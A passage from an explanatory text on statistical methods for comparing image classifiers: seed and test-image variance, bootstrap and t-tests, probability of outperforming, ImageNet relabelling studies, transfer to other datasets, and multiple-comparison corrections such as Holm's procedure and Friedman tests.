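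Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, used both tests with ten seeds per method on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes. The study adds a loss term whose strength adapts during training, in a setting where the model selects which images people should label next. This raised accuracy by 1.74 points on ResNet-50 and 1.83 points on ResNet-18, and the gains remained significant under both tests after Holm's correction. A simpler version with a constant, separately tuned strength did slightly better, but the paired tests did not establish that either version was superior or that the two were equivalent. A non-significant difference leaves both possibilities open, and a confidence interval for the gap shows how large a difference the data still allow.

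### Why these tests leave out the test images

Both t-tests measure only the variation among runs, so a significant result means that A has the higher average accuracy *on these images*.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an extreme example. On 100 true-or-false questions, one model gets 50 right and another gets 52, and neither ever changes its answers. Repeating the evaluation would show no variation, so the lead would look certain in any test over repetitions, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse it.

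To include both sources of uncertainty, a researcher needs the per-image results of every run. The calculation has five steps:

1. For each image i, compute the share of A's runs that classify it correctly, and the same for B.
2. Subtract the second share from the first to get dᵢ. The average of the dᵢ is the gap between the two methods.
3. Compute the standard deviation of the dᵢ across images, s_images, and divide it by √n.
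4. Estimate how much each method's *true* accuracy varies between runs, σ_true, with Jordan's formula, which removes the noise of the finite test set.
5. Combine the parts:

SE² = s_images² / n + (σ²_true,A + σ²_true,B) / k.

The formula follows from splitting the result of one run on one image into four parts: the method's average accuracy, the difficulty of the image for that method, the overall quality of the run, and a remainder specific to that run on that image. The spread of the dᵢ across images captures the image difficulties and the remainders. The quality of a run moves every dᵢ by the same amount, so it doesn't affect this spread and has to be added separately. Wang similarly notes that when a language model samples its answers, the randomness acts on each question separately, but a training seed can affect all of them at once.

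More runs shrink the run-quality term and average out the remainders, but they do not affect the image difficulties. Some images are persistently easier for A's networks and others for B's, so a sample with more of the images that are easier for A favours A no matter how many times we train each method.

To see how large this persistent part is, let p_A and p_B be the shares of all possible runs of A and B that get a given image right. The share of images on which one run of A and one run of B are discordant is then

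q = average of (p_A − p_B)² + average of p_A(1 − p_A) + average of p_B(1 − p_B).

Only the first term persists. Each of the other two is half the share of images that are discordant between two runs of the same method. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that a supervised ResNet-50 was discordant with its retrained copy on 8.5% of ImageNet and with a fine-tuned SimCLR model on 12.8%. If we assume that two SimCLR runs would also be discordant on 8.5%, the other two terms add up to 8.5%, and the persistent term is 12.8 − 8.5 = 4.3%.

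The next table puts these shares into the formula, with Jordan's 0.034 points for σ_true:

| Runs per method | Standard error over seeds only (points) | Standard error over seeds and images (points) | 95% margin for new images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.17 | ±0.33 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.11 | ±0.22 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | ±0.20 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.09 | ±0.19 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.09 | ±0.18 |

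Using five runs instead of one reduces the margin of error by a third, but going from ten to 50 barely reduces it further. A gap of 0.17 points would be significant over five seeds, but showing that it holds for new images would require more test images, however many seeds were used.

With only a few runs, the ordinary standard deviation of each method's accuracies is a cautious substitute for σ_true. It counts part of the noise twice, but with five runs this only raises the standard error in the table from 0.11 to 0.13.

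Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap, a simulation that avoids the formula. It extends the paired bootstrap by redrawing each method's runs as well as the test examples. If the runs are paired by seed, both methods use the same redrawn seeds. Otherwise, seeds are redrawn separately for each method. The proof behind the procedure assumes many seeds and many examples, so the procedure is less reliable with three or five runs.

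"The MultiBERTs: BERT Reproductions for Robustness Analysis" uses the Multi-Bootstrap to compare two ways of training BERT on text with swapped gender pronouns. One adds the text at the end of pretraining, and the other uses it from the start. Each method had 25 pretraining runs, and the test sentences covered 60 occupations. Using the text from the start reduced the gender association by about 0.06 more than adding it at the end.

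| What the bootstrap redrew | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who had tested only over seeds would have reported a clear improvement.

### Picard's supervised and self-supervised ResNet-50

Picard's ImageNet experiment includes the kind of comparison that many papers report, but with far more runs than usual. It starts from two pretrained ResNet-50s, one supervised and one self-supervised with DINO. Each run attaches a new classifier, trains it for one epoch and then fine-tunes the whole network.

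| Pretraining | Runs | Mean ± standard deviation (%) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 50 | 75.48 ± 0.10 | 75.25 | 75.69 |
| Self-supervised (DINO) | 50 | 75.15 ± 0.08 | 74.98 | 75.35 |

The supervised lead is 0.33 points. Its standard error over seeds is

√(0.10²/50 + 0.08²/50) = 0.018 points,

so the lead is about 18 standard errors, and Welch's 95% interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37. Chance in the fine-tuning seeds cannot explain it.

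All 100 models were tested on the same validation images, though. Picard does not report how often one kind of model is right about an image and the other is wrong. If we assume this happens on 15% of images, the paired standard error for one model of each kind is 0.17 points, and the margin for new images is ±0.34 points, slightly more than the lead.

Averaging over 50 seeds improves on this, because part of the 15% comes from fine-tuning noise. If the errors within each method are nearly independent across images, as Jordan found for fully trained networks, the squared standard deviations measure that noise. The part that remains is

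√(0.173² − 0.10² − 0.08²) = 0.12 points,

which gives a margin of about ±0.23. The lead then probably holds for new images, but it amounts to 2.8 standard errors instead of 18. It would stop being significant if single models were discordant on more than about 22% of images.

Pretraining is a third source of uncertainty. Picard had one pretrained checkpoint per method, so for a claim about pretraining methods, k is 1, not 50. If repeating the pretraining moved each method's mean by 0.2 points, the amount seen in three MAE pretraining runs evaluated with a probe, the gap between two single checkpoints would have a standard error of 0.28 points from pretraining alone.

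| Claim | Standard error (points) | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning these two checkpoints, on these images | 0.018 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning these two checkpoints, on new images (15% discordant assumed) | 0.12 | 2.8 |
| The two pretraining methods, on new images (0.2 points of pretraining noise also assumed) | 0.31 | 1.1 |

The two methods also received different amounts of fine-tuning. A supervised run took about two hours and a self-supervised run a little over three, because the DINO backbone needed more steps to reach comparable accuracy. The extra training favours the self-supervised backbone, so it cannot explain the supervised lead. But both schedules were short. The supervised checkpoint was 76.1% accurate as released, about 0.6 points higher than after Picard's fine-tuning, and longer schedules could change the gap in either direction.

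The results clearly support only the claim that, with these two fine-tuning schedules, the supervised checkpoint has a higher average accuracy on the ImageNet validation set than the DINO checkpoint. They don't settle whether supervised pretraining suits ResNet-50 better than DINO does.

### The probability of outperforming

With enough runs, a t-test will detect a gap of any size. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore ask how often A would beat B if someone ran each method once. They estimate this probability, P(A > B), as the share of k pairs of runs in which A has the better result. The procedure is:

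1. Train both methods k times, pairing the runs where possible.
2. Calculate the share of pairs that A wins.
3. Redraw the pairs with replacement many times to get a 95% interval for that share.
4. Conclude that A is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

The first condition rules out chance. The second rejects improvements that are real but too small to matter in a single run. It is fairly lenient because it only requires that the data do not exclude 0.75, so an estimate of 0.68 can pass.

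If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the probability is

P(A > B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With equal spreads, 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 0.95 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points for a method whose runs have a standard deviation of 0.10. In Picard's experiment, the supervised checkpoint would win 99.5% of single runs.

Bouthillier and colleagues simulated three ways of deciding which of two methods is better, using the variances from their five tasks. Two of these, comparing averages and applying their own criterion, used 50 runs per method.

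| Rule for preferring A | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, A ahead by about two standard deviations | About 10% | About 75% |
| Averages, A ahead by about two standard deviations | Below 5% | About 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, threshold 0.75 | About 5% | About 30% |

A false positive means preferring A when the methods are equally good, and a false negative means failing to prefer A when it would win at least 75% of single-run comparisons. The required lead of two standard deviations matches the average published improvement. Without this requirement, comparing single runs would produce many more false positives, because A would come out ahead half the time even when the methods are equally good.

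These results are strong evidence against relying on single runs, but they don't count against t-tests, which the simulation did not include. Comparing averages missed so many improvements because the required lead stayed at two standard deviations even with 50 runs. A t-test requires a smaller lead as the number of runs grows, as Bouthillier and colleagues note. With 50 independent, normally distributed results per method, it would detect a gap at the 0.75 threshold more than 99% of the time. However, it would also accept gaps as small as 0.4 standard deviations, at which A wins only 61% of single runs.

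The criterion also uses the runs less efficiently. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 runs per method, so that the test misses an improvement at the threshold only 5% of the time. That number comes from a formula for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B. Counting wins in only 29 pairs would miss such an improvement about 17% of the time. If accuracies are normally distributed, a t-test needs about 24 runs per method for a 5% miss rate, under the same one-sided 5% limit on false positives.

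For three to ten runs, Welch's test with a confidence interval for the gap is the better main result. P(A > B) is a useful addition because it is easy to understand and relevant to someone who will train only once. Its meaning depends on what varied between the runs. Bouthillier and colleagues drew new training and test images each time, so their probability includes that variation. A probability based on seeds alone, with one fixed test set, leaves it out, as does a t-test over seeds.

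### When only one pretraining run is affordable

One pretraining run of each method gives no estimate of the spread between runs, so neither t-test is possible. A researcher could borrow a standard deviation σ from elsewhere. To be statistically significant, a gap must then exceed 1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.8σ, or 0.28 points for a σ of 0.10. For self-supervised pretraining, the borrowed value is mostly a guess, because σ was 0.2, 0.6 and 2.9 points for the three methods with repeated ViT-S pretraining described earlier. Those values would require gaps of 0.55, 1.7 and 8 points.

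It is better to make a claim about the checkpoints and support it with a paired test on the per-image results. For example, "Our checkpoint is more accurate than the released DINO checkpoint under a linear probe" is a useful claim that can be tested with one run.

The researcher may still be able to get some evidence about the method by pretraining a smaller backbone several times with each method and testing the gap there. If that gap is much larger than the noise and the single large run is consistent with it, the claim about methods becomes more plausible. It remains an extrapolation, since both the gap and the spread may change with scale.

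Often the baseline has several runs and the new method has only one. Sellam and colleagues advise reporting where the single result falls in the distribution of the baseline's results, and interpreting it conservatively because the new method's variance is unknown. If we assume that both methods have the same variance, the single result differs significantly from the baseline when it falls outside the baseline's 95% prediction interval. With five baseline runs and a standard deviation of 0.10 points, it must differ from the baseline mean by more than 0.30 points. Running each method three times, also six runs in total, would have reduced the required difference between means to 0.23 points and given some indication of whether the new method is stable. A laboratory that can do six pretraining runs should therefore divide them equally between the two methods.

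## Judging whether a gap that is not noise matters

A gap can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter. If two models are discordant on 10% of images, the 95% margin for their gap is ±0.28 points on 50,000 images but only ±0.03 points on five million. On the larger set, a lead of 0.04 points would be significant, even though it is only one image in 2,500. Extra seeds shrink the margin for a comparison of methods in the same way.

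### The smallest gap worth having

Researchers can decide in advance how large a gap must be to matter. A good starting point is the extra resources a change needs, such as training time. Wightman and colleagues' A1 recipe takes twice as long to train as A2. Over ten seeds, A1 averaged 80.24% and A2 averaged 79.68%, so the extra time (with slightly different regularisation) gained 0.56 points. A new objective that also doubles the training time should gain more than that, because researchers could have trained the baseline for longer instead. If a change needs no extra resources, 0.1 points may be enough.

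The starting accuracy matters too. Going from 80.0% to 80.3% removes 1.5% of the errors, while going from 98.0% to 98.3% removes 15%. Another option is to require a minimum probability that one classifier outperforms the other, such as the 75% that Bouthillier and colleagues use.

Whichever standard researchers choose, they should fix it before they see the results.

### Three verdicts from one interval

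With a threshold of 0.5 points, the gap matters if its whole 95% interval lies above 0.5 (or below −0.5, if the other model is ahead). It is too small to matter if the whole interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Otherwise, the question is undecided.

| 95% interval for the gap (points) | Significant? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 1.00 | Yes | Matters |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | Yes | Too small to matter |
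| −0.04 to 0.64 | No | Undecided |
| −0.15 to 0.25 | No | Too small to matter |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | Yes | Undecided |

The second and third rows are the two 150-image leads from the McNemar's test example. In the second row, the gap is clearly not noise, but it is too small to matter by this standard (the upper limit is 0.496 before rounding). In the third row, the gap is not significant, but that does not mean there is no difference, since the true gap could be as large as 0.64 points.

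Showing that two models are practically equal requires an equivalence test, since a non-significant result is not enough. The usual equivalence test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a gap of 0.5 or more and the other against a gap of −0.5 or less. Both are significant exactly when the 90% interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so requiring the 95% interval in the table to lie in that range is slightly stricter.

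It is hard to show that two models' accuracies are within a narrow threshold of each other. When two ResNet-50s are trained in the same way, one is right and the other wrong on 8.5% of ImageNet, which gives a 90% margin of ±0.21 points on the difference in their accuracies. Even if they got the same number of images right, 50,000 images would be too few to show that their true accuracies are within 0.1 points of each other, which would take about 230,000.

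### Testing old models on new images

All these intervals are about other images of the same kind. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* put this to the test by building ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new images that imitates the validation set as closely as possible. The researchers went through four steps:

1. They searched Flickr, the source of nearly all the validation images, mostly for photographs from the year after the 2012 release. This gave 208,145 candidates.
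2. They showed each candidate to at least ten crowd workers, mixed in with original validation images, and recorded the share of workers who confirmed the class.
3. They drew ten images per class so that these shares roughly matched those of the original images.
4. They checked every chosen image by hand and replaced incorrect ones and near-duplicates.

They then tested 67 existing models. ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 63.3%, and the drops for all the convolutional networks ranged from 10.3 to 13.6 points. Let A be a model's accuracy on a test set and T its true accuracy on an unlimited supply of such images. The drop then has three parts:

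A_old − A_new = (A_old − T_old) + (T_old − T_new) + (T_new − A_new).

The first part is inflation from tuning models on the old test images. The second arises if the new images are harder, and the third is sampling error, at most about one point here.

If years of tuning on the validation set had inflated the scores, the later and more accurate models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. In fact they lost slightly less. The fitted line, in percent, was

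new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old images was worth about 1.1 points on the new ones. The drop seems to come mainly from harder images. When the researchers picked the candidates that the most workers had confirmed, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. They do not rule out that reuse lowered every model's new score by the same amount, but that would not affect the gaps.

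Mania and colleagues suggest that reuse did so little harm because models share many mistakes, so a hundred of them have far fewer than a hundred independent chances to fit the sample by luck. Even without this effect, 50,000 images are enough to estimate the accuracy of 257,397 models to within one point, with 95% probability, if nobody chose the models by their test results. But a one-point tolerance is little help in judging a gap of 0.3 points. With a tolerance of 0.3 points, the guarantee would not cover even one model, because a single accuracy of about 76% has a margin of ±0.38 points.

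The ranking as a whole held up extremely well. Spearman's correlation between the old and new ranks is 0.997. Even so, 35 of the 67 models changed places, including all of the top four, which are two networks in two software versions each:

| Model | Old accuracy (%) | Old rank | New accuracy (%) | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (TensorFlow) | 82.9 | 1 | 72.2 | 3 |
| PNASNet (PyTorch) | 82.7 | 2 | 72.1 | 4 |
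| NASNet (TensorFlow) | 82.7 | 3 | 72.2 | 2 |
| NASNet (PyTorch) | 82.5 | 4 | 72.2 | 1 |

In the old ranking, 47 pairs of adjacent models were at most 0.3 points apart, and 17 of those pairs swapped order on the new images. Only one of the other 19 pairs did. If such small leads meant nothing, about half of the 47 pairs would have swapped, so these leads carry some information, but not much.

Many of the swaps are probably noise in the new scores, so a swap does not prove that the old order was wrong. With 15% of images discordant, a gap on 10,000 images has a margin of ±0.76 points, and the seed adds further variation. The replication is good evidence that gains of several points on ImageNet were real, but much weaker evidence for a ranking that depends on a few tenths of a point.

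### Wrong labels and several right answers

New images labelled in the same way would have the same kinds of label errors. If one model benefits from those errors, the benefit will look like a real gap in any significance test, however many images there are.

The crowd workers who confirmed ImageNet's labels saw only one proposed class at a time, so they could accept a plausible label when another class fit better. For example, one image labeled "quill" shows a feather boa. A single label is also arbitrary when a picture shows several classes, and a few pairs of classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same.

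Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation set to create ImageNet-ReaL. Six models proposed labels for each image. If they all agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged whether each proposed class was present, and a statistical model combined their answers according to each rater's estimated reliability. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and the researchers discarded the 3,163 images without a label. A prediction is correct if it matches any of the image's labels.

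Among the weaker half of the models they tested, a gain of one point on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on ReaL. Among the stronger half, it corresponded to only 0.51. Individual gaps changed in different ways:

| Comparison | Lead on original labels (points) | Lead on ReaL (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student over BiT-L, the two best single models | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| CPC v2 (self-supervised, then fine-tuned) over Assemble-ResNet-50 (supervised) | 0.49 | 0.51 |
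| SimCLR (self-supervised) over ResNet-50 (supervised) | 0.46 | −0.12 |
| Assemble-ResNet-50 over ResNeXt-101 with extra training data | 0.11 | −0.37 |

Some of the shrinkage happens because strong models learn which label the original dataset tends to use when several are valid. Pictures of desktop computers, for example, usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which have labels of their own. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the original label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time. Learning this pattern raises a model's accuracy on the original labels without making it better at recognising objects.

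But ReaL has its own bias. BiT-L, CPC v2 and the ResNeXt-101 in the table were among the six models that proposed labels, so raters could always consider their first choices. Noisy Student's first choice could count as correct only if it was the original label or one of the six models had also proposed it. The proposals covered 97.1% of the correct labels in a sample checked by experts, so the bias is probably small, but the gaps between the models are small too.

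### 150 images against thousands of doubtful labels

The newest full audit is ReImageNet, by Volkov and colleagues. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every object that a viewer would notice immediately. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ReImageNet with ReaL and found that they agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. A lead of 0.3 points looks small next to these numbers:

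| Images in the validation set | Approximate number | Compared with a 150-image lead |
|---|---|---|
| Original label wrong, according to ReImageNet | 6,000 | 40 times |
| No ImageNet class present (included in the row above) | 1,900 | 13 times |
| Several valid labels, according to ReImageNet | 16,700 | 111 times |
| ReImageNet and ReaL disagree about the original label | 7,000 | 47 times |

Most of these images don't affect the gap, because both models match the label or both miss it. But the 6,000 wrong labels could account for the whole lead if one model matched 150 more of them (2.5%) than the other.

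Something like this seems to have happened with EfficientNetV2, a supervised network, and the largest SigLIP 2 model, which learned from images with captions. On the 48,114 images with at least one valid class, EfficientNetV2 leads by 0.33 points with the original labels (87.07% against 86.74%), or 159 images. With the new labels, it trails by 0.76 points (88.23% against 88.99%), or about 370 images. About 250 of those come from images whose original label was wrong. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same reversal in an earlier relabelling of 625 classes.

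Volkov and colleagues warn that model suggestions may have influenced their annotators. Some suggestions came from OpenCLIP, which learned from captioned images, as SigLIP 2 did, so the new labels may slightly favour models of this kind. The new labels also contain errors. When Kisel and colleagues' annotators rechecked difficult images where the language model GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, they adopted or added its answer in about half the cases.

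Comparisons between supervised and self-supervised models may be less sensitive to these errors if both use ImageNet's training labels at some stage. DINOv3 classified the images with a kNN probe, which relies on those labels, and EfficientNetV2's lead over it fell only from 0.58 to 0.54 points after relabelling. But this is only one pair, and SimCLR's lead over ResNet-50 disappeared on ReaL.

Label errors are especially common among the images that existing models still get wrong. Guo tested 66 supervised classifiers and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. According to ReImageNet, 61% of those with a clear annotation have the wrong label. If a new model's answers match the labels on these images, it may well be reproducing label errors.

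Scoring the same predictions against the original, ReaL and ReImageNet labels takes almost no extra compute. If two models rank in the same order under all three, label errors probably don't explain the gap. ImageNet-V2 also tests the models on new images, but Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of its 10,000 labels are wrong. The results can conflict. With recipe A1, ResNet-50 and ViT-B tie at 80.4% on the original labels, but ResNet-50 leads by 0.9 points on ReaL and ViT-B leads by 0.7 points on ImageNet-V2.

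### Whether the gap carries over to other datasets

Many people use an ImageNet model only as a starting point for another task, so they need to know whether its lead survives fine-tuning. Wightman and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50s pretrained with four recipes, using the same procedure for each and adapting its hyperparameters to each dataset:

| Test set | PyTorch default (%) | A3 (%) | A2 (%) | A1 (%) |
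|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 76.1 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 |
| Flowers-102 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.2 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| iNaturalist 2019 | 73.2 | 73.8 | 75.0 | 73.9 |

A1 leads the PyTorch default by 4.3 points on ImageNet but by no more than 0.7 on any other dataset, and the two tie on Flowers-102. A3 beats the default by 2.0 points on ImageNet but scores lower on three of the five other datasets. Wightman and colleagues suggest that A3's lower training resolution may be the cause.

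Part of the levelling is expected, because 97.9% accuracy on Flowers-102 leaves little room for improvement and fine-tuning can make up for differences in the starting weights. The smaller test sets also make the gaps uncertain. A2's lead of 1.1 points over A1 on iNaturalist is only 33 images, and if 15% of images were discordant, the margin of error would be ±1.4 points.

ImageNet accuracy is still informative when comparing models across a wider range of accuracies. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* cites work by Kornblith and colleagues, who retrained many ImageNet models on other datasets and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy usually did better there too. But a 4.3-point lead can almost disappear after fine-tuning, so a 0.3-point lead is a poor reason to choose one backbone over another for a different task.

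### When small gaps deserve attention

The best argument for small gains is that they can add up. ResNet-50's rise from 76.1% to 80.4% came from many changes to the training recipe, several of them small on their own. A reader who ignored every gain below 0.5 points would have dismissed three of the changes that Wightman and colleagues tested. Putting several altered copies of the same image in each batch added 0.28 points to A2. Stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training, added 0.44 to A1, and softening the labels added another 0.16.

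However, these gains are not additive. Stochastic depth improved A1 by 0.44 points, changed A2 by only 0.06, and made A3 0.49 points worse. A small gain therefore needs testing within the recipe that people will use.

Several small differences in the same direction can be convincing together even if none is convincing alone. Wightman and colleagues tried four variants of A2's augmentation and loss settings, with one run each. The variants scored between 79.57% and 79.62%, while A2 averaged 79.72% over 100 seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. Any one of these gaps could easily be due to chance. But the variants' average is 0.13 points below A2's mean, or about 2.5 standard errors, so as a group they are probably slightly worse.

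The same reasoning applies across datasets. If two methods were equally good and the datasets gave independent results, one of them would lead on all eight datasets only 0.8% of the time, however small the leads. But if each method uses a single pretrained backbone for all eight, the results are not independent, because one lucky pretraining run could help on every dataset.

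## Comparing many models and marking the best results in a table

A test at the 5% level keeps false positives rare in one comparison. A results table usually contains dozens of comparisons, so some false positives are likely even if each test is done correctly.

### False winners and Holm's procedure

Suppose that two methods are equally good on each of twelve datasets, and that a researcher tests the gap on each dataset separately. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, gives the chance of at least one false positive in m independent tests at level α as

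1 − (1 − α)ᵐ.

If two methods perform equally well, the chance of at least one false positive in twelve independent tests at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Half of the false positives would favour the baseline, so the chance that the new method falsely wins in at least one test is 1 − 0.975¹² = 26%.

Comparing every pair of k models takes k(k − 1)/2 tests, or 45 for ten models. These tests are not independent because they share models, but the corrections below still work.

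The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of five tests has to reach 0.01. Holm's procedure gives the same protection and detects more real differences:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. All those before it are significant, and the rest are not.

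Here is an invented example with five baselines:

| New method compared with | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1 | 0.004 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Baseline 2 | 0.011 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Baseline 3 | 0.015 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Baseline 4 | 0.030 | 0.0250 | No |
| Baseline 5 | 0.200 | 0.0500 | No |

Without a correction, four of the five would count as significant. With Bonferroni, only one would.

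The thresholds can rise while the chance of finding any false difference stays at or below 5%. Suppose m₀ of the m comparisons are between equal methods. The procedure can pass at most m − m₀ others before it reaches the first of these, so the threshold there is at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ p-values is that small is at most 5%.

Williams reports p-values from a comparison of a graph neural network and a large language model. The models picked the natural sentence from pairs of sentences that mixed two languages, with a separate test for each of 11 language pairs. McNemar's test gave p = 0.00067 for Turkish–English, p = 0.045 for Danish–English and values above 0.05 for the rest. Holm's procedure multiplies the smallest p-value by 11 and the next by 10, which gives 0.007 and 0.45, so only the Turkish–English difference remains significant.

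The correction has to include every comparison the researcher looked at, even those missing from the paper. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) warns against rescuing a disappointing result by shortening the running time, reducing the dataset or leaving out the strongest competitors until something becomes significant. It is better to plan fewer tests. Comparing a new method with nine baselines takes nine tests, while comparing all pairs takes 45. If all pairs matter, *Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning* (Ash, Wognum and colleagues, 2025) recommends Tukey's test, which handles them together and detects more differences than Bonferroni does.

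Williams prefers to estimate the probability that a gap is large enough to matter, partly because two methods are rarely exactly equal. This prevents trivial gaps from counting as discoveries. However, the largest of many estimated gaps is still probably an overestimate, and the simple version that Williams recommends does not shrink it.

### How an average over datasets is formed

Many papers summarise a model by its average accuracy over several datasets. *DINOv2* used the twelve datasets chosen for SimCLR, except that *DINOv2* replaced the bird dataset Birdsnap with CUB because Birdsnap was no longer available in full. DINOv3's developers used the same twelve for linear probes on nine frozen backbones. Perception Encoder had the highest average, 94.5%. The next three were AM-RADIOv2.5, which learned to imitate several other models, SigLIP 2 and DINOv3:

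| Dataset | AM-RADIOv2.5 (%) | SigLIP 2 (%) | DINOv3 (%) | AM-RADIOv2.5's lead over DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 96.5 | 97.7 | 96.9 | −0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.6 | −0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 95.0 | 92.7 | 96.0 | −1.0 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 82.8 | 85.1 | 81.1 | +1.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 95.4 | 96.5 | 95.0 | +0.4 |
| Aircraft | 91.7 | 88.7 | 88.2 | +3.5 |
| Pascal VOC | 90.3 | 91.0 | 88.2 | +2.1 |
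| DTD (textures) | 88.6 | 87.7 | 87.2 | +1.4 |
| Pets | 96.7 | 98.7 | 97.0 | −0.3 |
| Caltech-101 | 98.8 | 90.3 | 94.8 | +4.0 |
| Flowers-102 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| CUB (birds) | 91.5 | 90.3 | 92.4 | −0.9 |
| **Average** | 93.9 | 93.7 | 93.0 | +0.9 |

DINOv3's average accuracy over the twelve datasets is 93.0%. AM-RADIOv2.5's average is 0.87 points higher, but 7.5 of the 10.4 points in its total lead come from Caltech-101 and Aircraft. Without these two datasets, its average lead would be 0.29 points. The averages also don't show that it scores higher than DINOv3 on six datasets, lower on five and the same on one. Flowers-102 doesn't affect the ranking because all three models score 99.7% on it.

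Listing the individual results also lets readers check the average. SigLIP 2's twelve results average 93.1, but the reported average is 93.7. The error is probably in the Caltech-101 results, where each of the four models trained with text has exactly the same figure as on CUB. An average of 93.7 implies that SigLIP 2 scored about 97.0% on Caltech-101, so the listed 90.3% looks like a copying error.

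The average gap between two models also depends on the choice of datasets. Replacing a dataset on which they tie with one on which they differ by four points changes the average gap by 0.33 points, so averages from two papers are comparable only if both used the same datasets. Sometimes a single average is the wrong summary. In *TRL-BENCH*, Pang, Jian and colleagues (2026) used 16 tasks to test 20 models that turn data tables into features, and found that the models' quality depended on the task in a way no single leaderboard could capture.

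### Mean ranks and critical-difference diagrams

Ranking the models on each dataset and averaging the ranks stops one dataset with large gaps between models from dominating the comparison. Each tied model gets the average of the tied places. If we use 97.0% for SigLIP 2 on Caltech-101, the mean ranks are 1.83 for SigLIP 2, 1.92 for AM-RADIOv2.5 and 2.25 for DINOv3. SigLIP 2 comes first by mean rank, although AM-RADIOv2.5 has the higher average accuracy.

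Ranks don't show how large the gaps are. DINOv3's lead of 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, which is ten images, counts as much as a lead of several points on another dataset. A model's rank also depends on which other models are in the table. AM-RADIOv2.5 beats SigLIP 2 on six datasets and loses on five, so it has the better mean rank of the two if we remove DINOv3 from the table.

The Friedman test asks whether the mean ranks R₁ to R_k differ by more than chance would explain. For N datasets, its statistic is

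χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × (Σ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)² / 4),

which researchers compare with a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For the three models it is 1.2, or 1.3 after a correction for the tie, which gives a p-value of about 0.5. Twelve datasets therefore give no reason to rank these models in any particular order.

If the Friedman test is significant, a follow-up test looks for the pairs that differ. *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”* distinguishes comparisons between all pairs, for which researchers often use the Nemenyi test, from comparisons with one control method. In the Nemenyi test, two mean ranks must differ by at least the critical difference,

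CD = q √(k(k + 1) / 6N),

where q depends on the number of models. A critical-difference diagram places the models along a line by mean rank and draws a bar across each set of models whose ranks are too close to separate. With three models and twelve datasets, CD is 0.96, so one bar would cover all three models here.

| Models | CD with 12 datasets | CD with 51 datasets | Datasets at which a difference of one rank becomes significant |
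|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 11 |
| 5 | 1.76 | 0.85 | 38 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.90 | 184 |

The last column refers to the observed difference. Detecting a true difference of one rank reliably would take more datasets.

For only two models, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a better choice because it also ranks the gaps by size. Like the sign-flip test, it needs at least six datasets to reach the 5% level. AM-RADIOv2.5's lead over DINOv3 has a p-value of about 0.2.

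Finding many good datasets is hard. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 tabular datasets and kept only 51 after removing duplicates, artificial tasks and datasets with other problems. It summarises results with Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%. Like ranks, these ratings ignore the size of each win.

All these tests treat each dataset as a single observation. In Williams's language example, only the graph network was right on 66 German–English sentence pairs, and only the language model was right on 63. For Turkish–English, the counts were 30 and 64. The Friedman test treats the first result as a win for the graph network and the second as an equally large win for the language model. It also assumes that the datasets represent the tasks of interest, which may not be true of twelve datasets that researchers reuse because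 they are familiar.

### Bold type as a claim

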